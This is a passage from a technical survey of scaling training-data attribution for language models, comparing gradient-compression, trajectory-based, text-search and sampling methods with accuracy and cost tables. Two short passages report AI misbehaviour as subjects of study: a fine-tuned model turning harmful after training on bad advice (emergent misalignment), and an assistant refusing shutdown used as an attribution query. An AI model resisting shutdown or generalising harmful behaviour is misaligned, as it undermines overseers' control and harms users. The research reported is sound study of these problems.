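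For the GPT-2 layer with 147,456 dimensions, storing 4,096 directions takes 2.4 GB instead of 87 GB. Accuracy on GPT-2 levelled off long before the number of directions reached the full dimension, but Li and colleagues used only 256 and 512 directions for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models. In OLMo's largest layers at f = 16, the stored directions are 0.15% of the total, compared with 3% to 22% in the main GPT-2 runs. The curvature correction for the large models is much coarser, and Li and colleagues had no retrained models to check it against.

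The two compressions speed up different parts of a query. In the 211-second test, using single pairs alone cut the time to 11 seconds because the query read about 40 times less data from disk. Adding the truncated decomposition cut it to 7 seconds by reducing the arithmetic.

### Accuracy, size and speed

The next table gives results for GPT-2 small with batches of 487 queries. All the index sizes correspond to two bytes per stored number.

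| Method | Index | Time per batch | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB (curvature only) | 20 hours | 0.394 |
| LoRIF without factorization, f = 4 | 2,298 GiB | 1,548 s | 0.388 |
| LoGra, f = 8 | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.312 |
| LoRIF, f = 4, 32 pairs | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.343 |
| LoRIF, f = 4, 16 pairs | 256 GiB | 166 s | 0.306 |
| LoGra, f = 16 | 144 GiB | 56 s | 0.214 |
| LoRIF, f = 4, 1 pair | 16.6 GiB | 26 s | 0.207 |
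| LoGra, f = 32 | 36 GiB | 16 s | 0.137 |
| LoRIF, f = 16, 1 pair | 4.1 GiB | 3 s | 0.139 |

LoRIF's advantage is largest for small indexes. It matches LoGra's two lower scores with about a ninth of the space, but near the top of the accuracy range it needs almost half as much space as LoGra for the same score. In the second row, a stored index with enough dimensions comes within 0.006 of EK-FAC, so projection need not lose much accuracy. That index takes up 2.2 TiB for 119 million tokens, or about 21 KB per token.

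Other compressed methods did worse in the same setting. At 575 GiB, TrackStar scored 0.262 and a plain dot product of projected gradients scored 0.058. FactGraSS scored 0.097 at 16.6 GiB and 0.053 at 4.1 GiB, less than half of LoRIF's scores. However, FactGraSS mainly speeds up projection, and it can be combined with LoRIF. Adding a learned selection of gradient entries to LoRIF made projection and factorization 1.39 times as fast at 16.6 GiB, with almost no loss of accuracy, and 1.35 times as fast at 4.1 GiB, with some loss.

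For the two larger models, Li and colleagues indexed fine-tuning data and used the tail-patch score. Each batch had 1,000 queries. They built the OLMo indexes on one H200 processor and the Apertus indexes on two.

| Model and method | Index | Time to build | Time per batch | Tail-patch score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra, f = 128 | 1,639 GiB | 68 hours | 782 s | 0.55 |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, f = 128 | 81 GiB | 68 hours | 36 s | 0.50 |
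| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, f = 16 | 647 GiB | 72 hours | 470 s | 0.99 |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra, f = 512 | 1,815 GiB | 180 hours | 1,088 s | 0.18 |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, f = 256 | 334 GiB | 186 hours | 223 s | 0.26 |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, f = 64 | 1,335 GiB | 200 hours | 844 s | 0.39 |

The two models' scores are not comparable because the extra training step used 8 examples for OLMo and 48 for Apertus, at different learning rates. Within each model, the larger projection roughly doubles LoGra's score and still takes less disk space.

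LoRIF does not reduce the time to build an index, since the gradient pass accounts for nearly all of it. The larger of LoRIF's OLMo indexes takes four hours longer to build than LoGra's but saves 312 seconds per batch of 1,000 queries, so it recovers the extra time after 46 batches. For Apertus, this takes 25 batches at f = 256 and 295 at f = 64. For a few hundred queries, LoRIF saves no time overall, and the reasons to choose it are its accuracy and smaller index.

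### How far to trust a ranking

An LDS of 0.34 is a weak correlation. The square of a rank correlation is the share of the variation in ranks that the predictions account for, which is 16% for EK-FAC, 12% for the most accurate compressed LoRIF index and 2% for the smallest. Some of the remaining variation is noise from retraining, which no method could predict. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss from compression, measured with the team's own code. On a fine-tuned GPT-2, EK-FAC scored 0.257, and TrackStar, with 1,024 numbers per layer, scored 0.184.

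The top and bottom of a ranking are more reliable than one would expect from these numbers. For each of ten queries, Li and colleagues removed the top 1% of the training sequences and retrained GPT-2. The query's perplexity rose by an average of 2.9 with LoRIF's ranking and 2.8 with LoGra's. Removing the bottom 1% lowered it by 0.68 with LoRIF and 0.60 with LoGra. Both methods evidently find text that helps and text that hurts. With only ten queries, the difference between the methods when removing top-ranked sequences was statistically clear only when Li and colleagues removed a quarter of the corpus. In the leave-one-out test on 1,024 sequences, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra, so the ranking of individual examples is still imprecise.

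On the large models, the top result often has nothing to do with the query. Li and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, grade the top result for 1,000 queries per model. It rated LoRIF's result completely irrelevant for 18% of the OLMo queries and 16% of the Apertus queries, compared with 32% and 41% for LoGra. These percentages are not error rates, because an example can influence an output without resembling it. But a user who wants to explain one answer should look at many results and test the effect of removing the important ones.

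LoRIF has been tested at large scale only on fine-tuning data, with 2.2 million examples for OLMo and 3.8 million for Apertus, and it has not been tested on a pretraining corpus. To save compute, Li and colleagues truncated each example to 1,024 tokens for OLMo and 512 for Apertus, so the results miss any influence from later text. The OLMo data is for training step-by-step reasoning, which tends to run long, so truncation probably removed a good deal of text.

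### Fewer bits per number

An index can also shrink by storing each number less precisely. In *QLESS*, Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) stored gradients for 270,000 instruction-tuning examples at 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 bits per number. The index took 16.5 GB at 16 bits and 1.03 GB at 1 bit. They fine-tuned models on the 5% of examples that ranked highest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score on three benchmarks was 66.2 with 16-bit gradients, 65.9 with 1-bit gradients and 64.7 with a random 5%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the scores were 71.3, 70.7 and 70.4. Because selection with 16-bit gradients beat random selection by only 1.5 and 0.9 points, this test could easily miss a serious loss of ranking accuracy.

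Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, tested one-bit storage against retraining. Their method, EOGP, treats each weight matrix separately:

1. It fits EK-FAC and keeps the 262,144 directions with the largest corrected eigenvalues. It divides the gradient along each direction by the square root of the eigenvalue plus damping, which applies half of the curvature correction.
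2. It examines the resulting gradients of 10,000 examples and picks the combinations of directions that capture most of their size, typically 2,048 of them.
3. It stores only the sign of each number, plus one scale per matrix, the average absolute value.

For example, if the numbers are (3, −1, 2), the index stores (+, −, +) and a scale of 2. The query keeps its full precision, so a query of (1, 1, 2) gives an estimated dot product of 2 × (1 − 1 + 2) = 4, while the true value is 6. Over thousands of numbers, many of these errors cancel.

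For the open model OLMo 2 32B, storing one example takes 116 KB instead of 62 GB. On GPT-2, EOGP had a higher LDS at 96 KB per example than LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF had at 1,536 KB. Heo and colleagues could not retrain models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, so they measured agreement with EK-FAC's ranking. EOGP agreed with it more closely than the other methods at the same storage. EOGP starts from EK-FAC's directions, which might give it an advantage on this measure, but it still agreed more closely after they gave LoGra and GraSS the same curvature. Each ranking covered only 1,000 candidates, and the results may not hold for a full corpus, where TRAK's performance collapsed.

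Some methods need more than the signs. The table gives the median correlation between one-bit and 16-bit scores on GPT-2 for three sizes of one-bit storage per example.

| Method | 12 KB | 24 KB | 96 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOGP | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| LoRIF | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| LoGra, random projection | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GraSS | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.21 |

Heo and colleagues suggest that the half-correction makes the numbers more even in size, so one shared scale fits them better. LoGra's numbers vary more in size, and keeping only their signs would probably destroy most of an existing LoGra index's usefulness.

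EOGP also has to store the matrices that combine directions, which take up 481 GB for the 32-billion-parameter model regardless of the number of examples. That is about 4% of the size of an index of 100 million examples, but far more than the size of an index of a few thousand. The software has to load these matrices for each batch of queries. Processing 100 queries took a minute on one B200 even with only 1,000 stored examples.

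### Approximate search

All the timings so far are for exact search, which reads every stored gradient. Approximate nearest-neighbour search skips most of the gradients. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), the paper that introduced TracIn, proposed loading gradients into a library for this purpose, and Quirke and colleagues built approximate search into Bergson using the open-source library Faiss. The Faiss documentation gives the example of a search that returns a wrong result 10% of the time but is ten times as fast or uses a tenth of the memory.

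One setting in Bergson sorts the gradients into 1,024 clusters and compares a query only with those in the nearest clusters, ten by default. If the clusters are equally large, that is about 1% of the index, and LoGra's 782 seconds for OLMo would fall to about 8 seconds for a single query. The saving mostly disappears for large batches, because 1,000 unrelated queries would together need almost every cluster. Another setting, product quantization, saves memory but loses accuracy by splitting each gradient into thousands of short pieces and replacing each one with the number of the closest entry in a learned codebook.

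Nobody has measured how many influential examples these shortcuts miss. Quirke and colleagues report the LDS for four attribution methods but no figures for approximate search. Clustering works best when the right answers are much closer to the query than everything else. Many influential passages score only slightly higher than unrelated ones, so the search could easily skip their cluster. The search also returns only the top results, so it can't add up the influence of all the documents from one source.

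A user with a fixed list of queries can also do without an index. According to Bergson's *Gradient Collection* guide, the software can score each training gradient during the pass and then discard it, as Grosse and colleagues did. This takes very little disk space and needs no lossy compression.

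## Attribution that follows the whole training run

The influence functions described so far compute every gradient at one set of parameters, usually those of the finished model. But each training example acted on an earlier version of the model, and thousands of later updates weakened or strengthened its effect. Some methods follow this process through the training run. They need checkpoints, optimizer states or gradients from the run, which outsiders rarely have.

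### What the final checkpoint misses

An influence function gives two identical passages the same score even if one appeared on the first day of training and the other on the last. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) distinguish them in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* by using trajectory-specific leave-one-out. This measures how much the query's loss changes when an example is removed from the one batch in which it appeared and all the later steps are replayed with the same batches.

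For plain gradient descent, removing example z at step s changes the loss by approximately

ηₛ · ∇ℓ(query, θ_T)ᵀ · (I − η_{T−1}·H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}·H_{s+1}) · ∇ℓ(z, θₛ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, T is the number of steps, and ηₖ and Hₖ are the learning rate and the curvature of the loss at step k. Each bracket gives the effect of one later update on the shift that z caused. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a curvature of 10, each step multiplies the shift by 0.99, and less than a ten-thousandth of it is left after 1,000 steps. With a curvature of 0.1, about 90% is left after the same number of steps. With a curvature of −1, where the loss bends downwards, the shift grows to about 2.7 times its original size.

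A training example's effect fades fastest when later batches contain similar examples. An early passage about quantum computing matters little if the model later trains on many others, since those would have taught it the same things. The passage matters more if few others cover the topic.

Wang, Song and colleagues estimated influence throughout the training of Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile, a public text collection. Influence was very high in a brief opening phase, when gradients were large, then stayed low for a long stretch and rose gradually towards the end. In a separate experiment that supports this pattern, selecting high-quality batches only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting them throughout.

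A checkpoint that holds only parameters also lacks the optimizer's state. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. A training example changes both averages, so it continues to affect updates after its own batch has passed.

### Several checkpoints: TracIn and SOURCE

TracIn adds up gradient dot products at several checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate:

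score(z) = Σₜ ηₜ · ∇ℓ(query, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

This counts the immediate effect of training on z at each stage but omits the bracketed terms in the earlier formula, so it does not account for how later training weakens or amplifies that effect.

Storing the checkpoints is cheap, since ten copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take 160 GB, or about $40 a year at the storage price used earlier. Most of the cost comes from the gradients. Each checkpoint needs its own pass over the training data, and its own index because the query's gradient changes from one checkpoint to the next. Attribution with ten checkpoints therefore takes ten times the compute and disk space of attribution with one.

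SOURCE does include the later steps, in a simplified form. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divide the run into a few segments and treat the curvature and each example's gradient as constant within a segment. The long product then reduces to a short formula. If an example is equally likely to appear at any of a segment's K steps, its average effect in a direction with curvature c is proportional to

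(1 − (1 − ηc)ᴷ) / c

With a learning rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the formula gives 0.1 for a curvature of 10, the same as the inverse curvature in an influence function. For a curvature of 0.01, the undamped inverse is 100, but the formula gives about 1 because training was too short to move the parameters further. The length of the segment therefore limits the contribution of flat directions, much as damping does, but without an arbitrary constant.

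Each segment needs at least one curvature fit, for instance with EK-FAC, and one gradient pass. Three segments therefore take about three times the compute of an ordinary EK-FAC search.

### Exact differentiation: MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat the training run as one long calculation and differentiate all of it. The result is the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to the weight of every training example. The software works backwards:

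1. It computes the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final state, meaning the parameters and the optimizer's averages.
2. It loads the state and the batch from the step before, and differentiates that single update to find how much each example in the batch contributed.
3. It carries the gradient back through the same update to the earlier state, and repeats until it reaches the first step.

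Training produces the states in forward order, but the calculation needs them in reverse. With AdamW, a state has three numbers per parameter. At four bytes per number, that is 96 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model, so saving every state is impractical for a long run.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that recreates training states when they are needed instead of storing them all. If training is deterministic, restarting from a saved state reproduces all the states after it. The algorithm splits the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then splits each segment the same way, starting with the last. For N steps, it needs on the order of k · log_k(N) saved states and runs the training 1 + log_k(N) times. With k fixed, disk space grows as log N and compute as N log N.

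Bergson, the attribution library from Quirke and colleagues, offers this scheme and a second one. The second scheme's compute grows only as N, and its disk space and memory grow as √N. The table compares the two schemes for 16,384 training steps and states of 96 GB. The √N row assumes that the software saves every 128th state, then replays one segment at a time while holding that segment's 128 states in memory. The log N row uses k = 2.

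| Scheme | States held at once | Space | Training steps to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save everything | 16,384 | 1,570 TB | 16,384 |
| √N | 256 | 25 TB | 33,000 |
| log N | 28 | 2.7 TB | 246,000 |

These figures leave out constant factors and the backward sweep, but the √N scheme looks like the better choice here. Storing its 25 TB would cost about $18 a day, and it avoids 13 further training runs. The gap narrows if the older scheme uses a larger k. With k = 128, its formulas also give 256 states, and three training runs.

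In practice, each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, according to Ilyas and Engstrom. A hundred separate queries would take as much compute as 300 to 500 training runs. That rules out MAGIC for frontier pretraining, but it can be practical for a short fine-tuning run.

An average over many outputs counts as a single query, which also helps. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to find which tokens most influenced its score on a biosecurity test. They trained only small LoRA adapters, which kept the optimizer states small. Retraining without the highest-ranked 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

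MAGIC also requires the developer to fix every source of randomness in training and to use a training routine in which small changes to the data have smooth effects on the result. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary routines often fail the second condition and produce infinite derivatives. Changing the routine can fix this, though finding the right change may take some work. A simpler remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and differentiate only through the steps that follow, but the scores then omit the effect of data used in those first steps.

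### Including the optimizer: AdamW-influence

Methods that use the product formula with approximate curvature fall between TracIn and MAGIC. Most assume plain gradient descent, even for models trained with AdamW. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW that tracks how removing an example changes the parameters and both of the optimizer's running averages. This version takes three times the working memory and compute of the one for plain gradient descent.

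AdamW also complicates compression. It rescales each parameter separately, but random projection mixes parameters together, so the rescaling no longer applies to the compressed gradient. AdamW-influence instead keeps a random subset of the gradient's entries, called a mask. One small mask loses a lot of information, so for language models Deng and colleagues averaged the scores from ten masks.

The table gives the rank correlation with trajectory-specific leave-one-out retraining.

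| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Using the right optimizer greatly reduces the error, but the error still grows with the learning rate. In tests on small image classifiers, it also grew with the number of training steps after the example. Both methods assume that effects are proportional to the size of the change, and each later step adds a small error to that approximation.

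This is a serious concern for pretraining. The Llama run had only 64 steps, whereas pretraining can last hundreds of thousands, usually at much higher learning rates. However, Wang, Song and colleagues proved that the error of the plain gradient descent formula stays bounded however long training lasts, if the learning rate is small enough for the length of the run. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, and nobody has tested the result on a long run of a large model.

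### Accuracy against retraining

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on encyclopedia text. They retrained the model 400 times on subsets of the data and computed the LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, over 50 queries.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | a few segments | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | final checkpoint | 0.26 |
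| TrackStar | final checkpoint, compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Methods that use more information rank higher, and the drop after MAGIC is very large. Part of MAGIC's advantage comes from the test itself. Ilyas and Engstrom designed this kind of test to measure how well a method predicts changes in one particular model, with the random seed and data order fixed. MAGIC differentiates through that exact training run. EK-FAC does not use the data order, so it can at best predict the average effect of retraining.

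MAGIC's predictions also hold only for small changes to the data, because they are based on a derivative. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the examples, MAGIC's LDS was close to 1 (0.97 for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model). The LDS fell as they increased the share removed to 20%.

Liu and colleagues used the 16-step leave-one-out test described earlier to compare methods on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each cell in the next table gives the rank correlation and the time to score all 64 queries on one B200 processor, excluding the training run. The masked versions of AdamW-influence average over ten masks of the stated size per layer.

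| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.85 in 1,137 s | out of memory | out of memory |
| MAGIC (Bergson) | 0.83 in 1,265 s | out of memory | out of memory |
| SOURCE (Bergson) | 0.77 in 846 s | 0.28 in 28,026 s | out of disk space |
| AdamW-influence, masks of 8,192 | 0.76 in 28 s | 0.64 in 103 s | 0.63 in 170 s |
| AdamW-influence, masks of 512 | 0.68 in 10 s | 0.53 in 51 s | 0.44 in 73 s |
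| EK-FAC (Bergson) | 0.68 in 171 s | 0.43 in 4,560 s | out of memory |
| EK-FAC (dattri-LLM) | 0.66 in 17 s | 0.43 in 447 s | 0.40 in 3,444 s |
| TrackStar (Bergson) | 0.52 in 34 s | 0.33 in 289 s | 0.37 in 368 s |

Bergson's MAGIC took about 20 seconds per query on GPT-2, with a training set of only 65,536 tokens. TrackStar scored all 64 queries in not much more than 20 seconds. SOURCE did well on GPT-2, but on the 1.5-billion-parameter model it took nearly eight hours and ranked below every other method. On OLMo, it exceeded the 1 TB disk limit. Liu and colleagues ran it with four segments of two checkpoints each, so it needed eight sets of parameters and curvature factors.

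Masked AdamW-influence is the most promising method for large models. On OLMo-3-7B, it was faster and more accurate than EK-FAC, even though ten masks of 8,192 entries each cover less than 0.2% of one of the model's large MLP matrices. However, the conditions favoured it, because errors have little time to build up in a run of 16 steps.

EK-FAC's score varies widely between tests. On GPT-2 small it was 0.39 in Li and colleagues' experiments, 0.26 in Bergson's and 0.66 to 0.68 in this test. Li and colleagues removed half of the data at a time and averaged over several models. Quirke and colleagues followed a single fine-tuning setup, while Liu and colleagues removed single sequences from a very short run. The score depends on the amount of data removed, the treatment of randomness, and the run's length and learning rate. MAGIC's 0.98 and AdamW-influence's 0.85 therefore do not show which method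 is more accurate, and the two scored almost the same when they ran in the same test.

### Capturing gradients during training

Training already computes each layer's inputs and output gradients, so recording them at that point would avoid running the model over the corpus again.

Quirke and colleagues estimate that collecting gradients slows training by 17%. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take 89 hours on one A100, and collecting gradients would add about 15 hours if the slowdown were the same. Choe and colleagues' separate LoGra pass took 59 hours. The extra time depends on what the software does with the gradients. When Liu and colleagues used them to drop the least useful half of each batch, the time per training step rose from 89 to 146 milliseconds.

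Capturing gradients during training saves compute but not disk space. The compressed gradients take up as much room as an index built afterwards, and a second pass over the same data produces a second set. Higher accuracy takes more space, since ten masks of 8,192 entries hold 20 times as many numbers per layer as the LoGra index of Llama 3 8B, which took 3.5 TB for a billion tokens. AdamW-influence also needs the optimizer's averages for the entries in the masks at every step.

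A gradient captured during training is computed from the parameters at that step, whereas EK-FAC and LoGra use the final parameters. This can be an advantage, because Chang and colleagues suspected that passages the model learned from early have almost no gradient left by the final checkpoint, whereas a gradient captured at the time would still be large. But comparing the captured gradient with a query requires either the query's gradient at the same step or a way to carry the training gradient forward to the end of the run.

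When the queries are known in advance, the scores can be computed while the model trains, without storing any gradients. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for this called In-Run Data Shapley. It is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which is an example's average contribution over all subsets of the other data. Computing this value normally takes a vast number of training runs. Within a single small update, however, the effects of the examples nearly add up, so each example's share is about the dot product of its gradient with the query's gradient, times the learning rate. Summing these shares over all steps gives the score that TracIn would give with a checkpoint at every step.

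The software adds the queries to each training batch and computes the dot products from the layers' inputs and output gradients, without building any full gradient. On GPT-2 small, training ran at almost its normal speed. A second-order version, which also accounts for overlap between examples in the same batch, took about twice as long. Each query adds text to every batch, so with batches of 1,000 sequences, 100 queries of the same length would increase the text to process by 10%.

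Wang, Mittal and colleagues checked the scores by retraining. In a 10-billion-token sample of the Pile, about 16% of the text had a negative second-order score, meaning it made the model worse on held-out text. Without that text, training needed around 25% fewer steps to reach the same loss. The method assumes plain gradient descent, so the optimizer mismatch that Deng and colleagues measured probably affects it too. The method also adds up immediate effects, so it does not predict how the final model would differ if one example had been missing.

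Most questions about a model's behaviour come up only after people have used it. In-Run Data Shapley cannot handle these later queries because it needs each query's gradient at every past training step. Saved checkpoints allow an approximation, but computing it requires repeated gradient passes, as in TracIn.

Wang, Song and colleagues solve this problem with data value embeddings. They store compressed gradients during training, then go through them in reverse order and adjust each for the effect of later updates:

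e(z) = η · (g(z) − M · g(z))

Here g(z) is the stored gradient, and M is a running matrix built from the gradients and embeddings of all the later examples. The result is one vector per training example, which a user can compare with any new query's gradient at the final checkpoint, as with an ordinary index.

For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of the Pile, this backward sweep processed 668 examples a second, compared with 42 for LoGra. The two indexes were almost the same size, at 171 and 170 GB. The speeds exclude the time spent capturing gradients during training. The method uses the plain gradient descent formula, which Deng and colleagues found to be about half as accurate as AdamW-influence on language models.

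Developers have to plan for these methods before training starts. A developer who wants to use MAGIC later needs deterministic software, a smooth training routine, and a record of the random seeds and the contents of every batch. TracIn and SOURCE need intermediate checkpoints, and data value embeddings need storage for the gradients computed during training. Developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen often release only the final parameters, in which case outsiders can apply these methods only to their own fine-tuning.

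## Searching only part of the corpus

The methods described so far compute a gradient for every example they score. Scoring fewer examples or using a smaller model can save most of that compute, but the search then misses some of the influential text. Which text it misses depends on which method is used.

### Shortlisting by shared words

For some experiments, Grosse and colleagues ranked training sequences against each query by TF-IDF, a standard measure of how many distinctive words two texts share. They computed gradients only for the top 10,000 sequences per query. Each shortlist contains about 5 million tokens and would take roughly three A100-hours to process with the 52-billion-parameter model, compared with 3,000 for their scan of 10 million sequences. However, every query needs its own shortlist, while one scan can serve hundreds of queries. The shortlists for 1,000 queries would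 total 10 million sequences, the same number as in the scan.

The score adds up a weight for each token that the query and the sequence share. Their formula for the weight simplifies to

ln((C + 1) / (c + 0.5))

where C is the number of documents in the corpus and c is the number that contain the token. In a corpus of 10 million documents, a token that occurs in 100 of them has a weight of 11.5, and a token that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7. One rare word therefore counts as much as 17 common ones.

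The shortlists did contain some meaningful results. For the query in which the AI assistant refuses to be shut down, the top sequence was an imagined argument between the body parts of a chronically ill person, who wants it all to stop but always makes it through. But Grosse and colleagues warn that the filter biases the results considerably. It hides the abstract matches, which share few words with the query, and would remove most text in other languages, even though larger models generalise better across languages. If two queries have different influential sequences, the difference may come from the word matching rather than the model.

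Chang and colleagues' search of C4 shows how much word matching and influence differ. The table compares TrackStar's results on their factual queries with those of BM25, a close relative of TF-IDF, and Gecko, a model that matches texts by meaning.

| Method | MRR | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
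| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

BM25 is much better at finding passages that state the fact, but a training step on TrackStar's passages raises the probability of the answer 2.5 times as much as a step on BM25's. The tail-patch score favours gradient methods somewhat, but probably not enough to explain a gap this large. In the smaller test on encyclopedia sentences, the sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices. Gecko's low score suggests that matching by meaning instead of by words would not fix the problem.

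Many influential passages share a word with the query or its answer. Chang and colleagues found at least part of the answer's name in 62% of TrackStar's top results. A long enough shortlist might keep these passages, but a passage that shares only "Amsterdam" or "English" with the query would rank behind many closer matches.

Chang and colleagues also found that as models grew and trained on more text, TrackStar's results included more passages stating the fact being traced. Grosse and colleagues found that influential text became more abstract as models grew. These findings are compatible because the first concerns factual questions and the second mostly concerns open-ended replies. Word filters are therefore safer for tracing facts than for tracing attitudes or reasoning.

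Filters based on a text's content have a similar weakness. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful on unrelated topics. The team fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general test questions were harmful. Removing the 20% of examples that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference to that rate, whereas removing the 20% that EK-FAC ranked most influential lowered it to about 40%.

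### Exact-match search over trillions of tokens

Text search needs no gradients, so it can cover an entire corpus. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that does this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For "the cat saw the dog", the order is 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, since "cat" comes first and "the dog" last. All copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list, as the two copies of "the" are here, so the software can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. For a trillion tokens, this takes about 40 steps.

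The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token itself and 5 for its position in the list, compared with about 600 for TrackStar's gradient index. Liu, Min and colleagues built a 10 TB index of a 1.4-trillion-token corpus in about two days on one 128-core machine with no GPU. Counting the copies of a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this engine to connect a model's replies to its training data. Their system covers all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It works as follows:

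1. From each position in the reply, the software finds the longest run of tokens that occurs word for word in the training data. It drops runs that lie inside longer ones.
2. It keeps the most distinctive runs, one for every 20 tokens of the reply. To measure distinctiveness, it multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in a run, so long runs of rare words come first.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
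4. It ranks the documents with BM25 against the prompt and the reply.

For replies averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds. The system runs on an ordinary cloud machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 TB of solid-state storage. A language model judged 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant.

OLMoTrace does not measure influence, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents it returns as causes of the reply. The search never runs the model, so it would return the same documents if a person had written the reply. A match shows only that the model could have learned the phrase from that document. The model might have produced a common phrase without that document, and a document can affect a reply without sharing any phrase with it.

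The matches can also fall mostly outside the part of a reply that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision.

Small edits break exact matches too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested how well methods find the source of program code after its variables have been renamed. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's MRR was 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method's, because every new name interrupts the match. OLMoTrace did better only on very short snippets, which rarely contain a renamed variable.

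Newer engines relax this limit or reduce the size of the index. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a method that searches trillion-token corpora in under 0.3 seconds and finds matches even when words have been replaced, added or left out. It found test questions in training data that exact search had missed. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index intended for petabytes of text. Both methods still only compare text, so neither can show whether a document changed the model.

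### Random samples and the tail of influence

A random sample doesn't favour sequences that share words with the query, because every sequence has the same chance of selection. Whether it contains enough influential text depends on how unevenly influence is spread across the corpus.

Grosse and colleagues scored about 5 million random sequences and fitted curves to the 500 highest scores for each query. For most queries, the best fit was a power law, in which doubling the score always divides the number of sequences above it by the same factor. Extreme scores are therefore far more common than in a bell curve. For the shutdown query, the fitted exponent is 2.28. If it describes the density of scores, which is the only reading consistent with their statement that the standard deviation is infinite, the factor is about 2.4. If the same curve continued beyond the sample, a sample ten times as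 large would typically have a top score about six times as high.

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, but no single sequence had a large effect. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. No sequence scored that high for any of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They conclude that the model learned these replies from many sequences together. This makes sampling more useful, because a sample can show what kinds of text contributed even if it misses most of the documents.

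Grosse and colleagues then used the fitted curves to estimate how many sequences they had to sample to find ten with scores at least as high as the top ten from the TF-IDF shortlist. About 5 million were enough for most queries, and they scanned at least 10 million in the rest of their experiments. The estimate shows only that a sample of this size does as well as a word filter, not that it contains the most influential text in the corpus. They think they probably missed some sequences more influential than any they found.

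The models came from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports pretraining on 850 billion tokens, so the scan of 5.1 billion tokens covered about 0.6% of the pretraining text. This figure is less certain for the 6.4- and 22-billion-parameter models, which the paper does not list. A 0.6% sample would contain about six of the 1,000 most influential sequences in the corpus.

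Sampling is riskier when only a few documents matter. Suppose that m documents are relevant and the search covers a random fraction f of the corpus. The search misses any one of them with probability 1 − f, and all of them with probability (1 − f)ᵐ. The chance of including at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

For a single document, this is just f. For a 95% chance, f has to be about 3/m.

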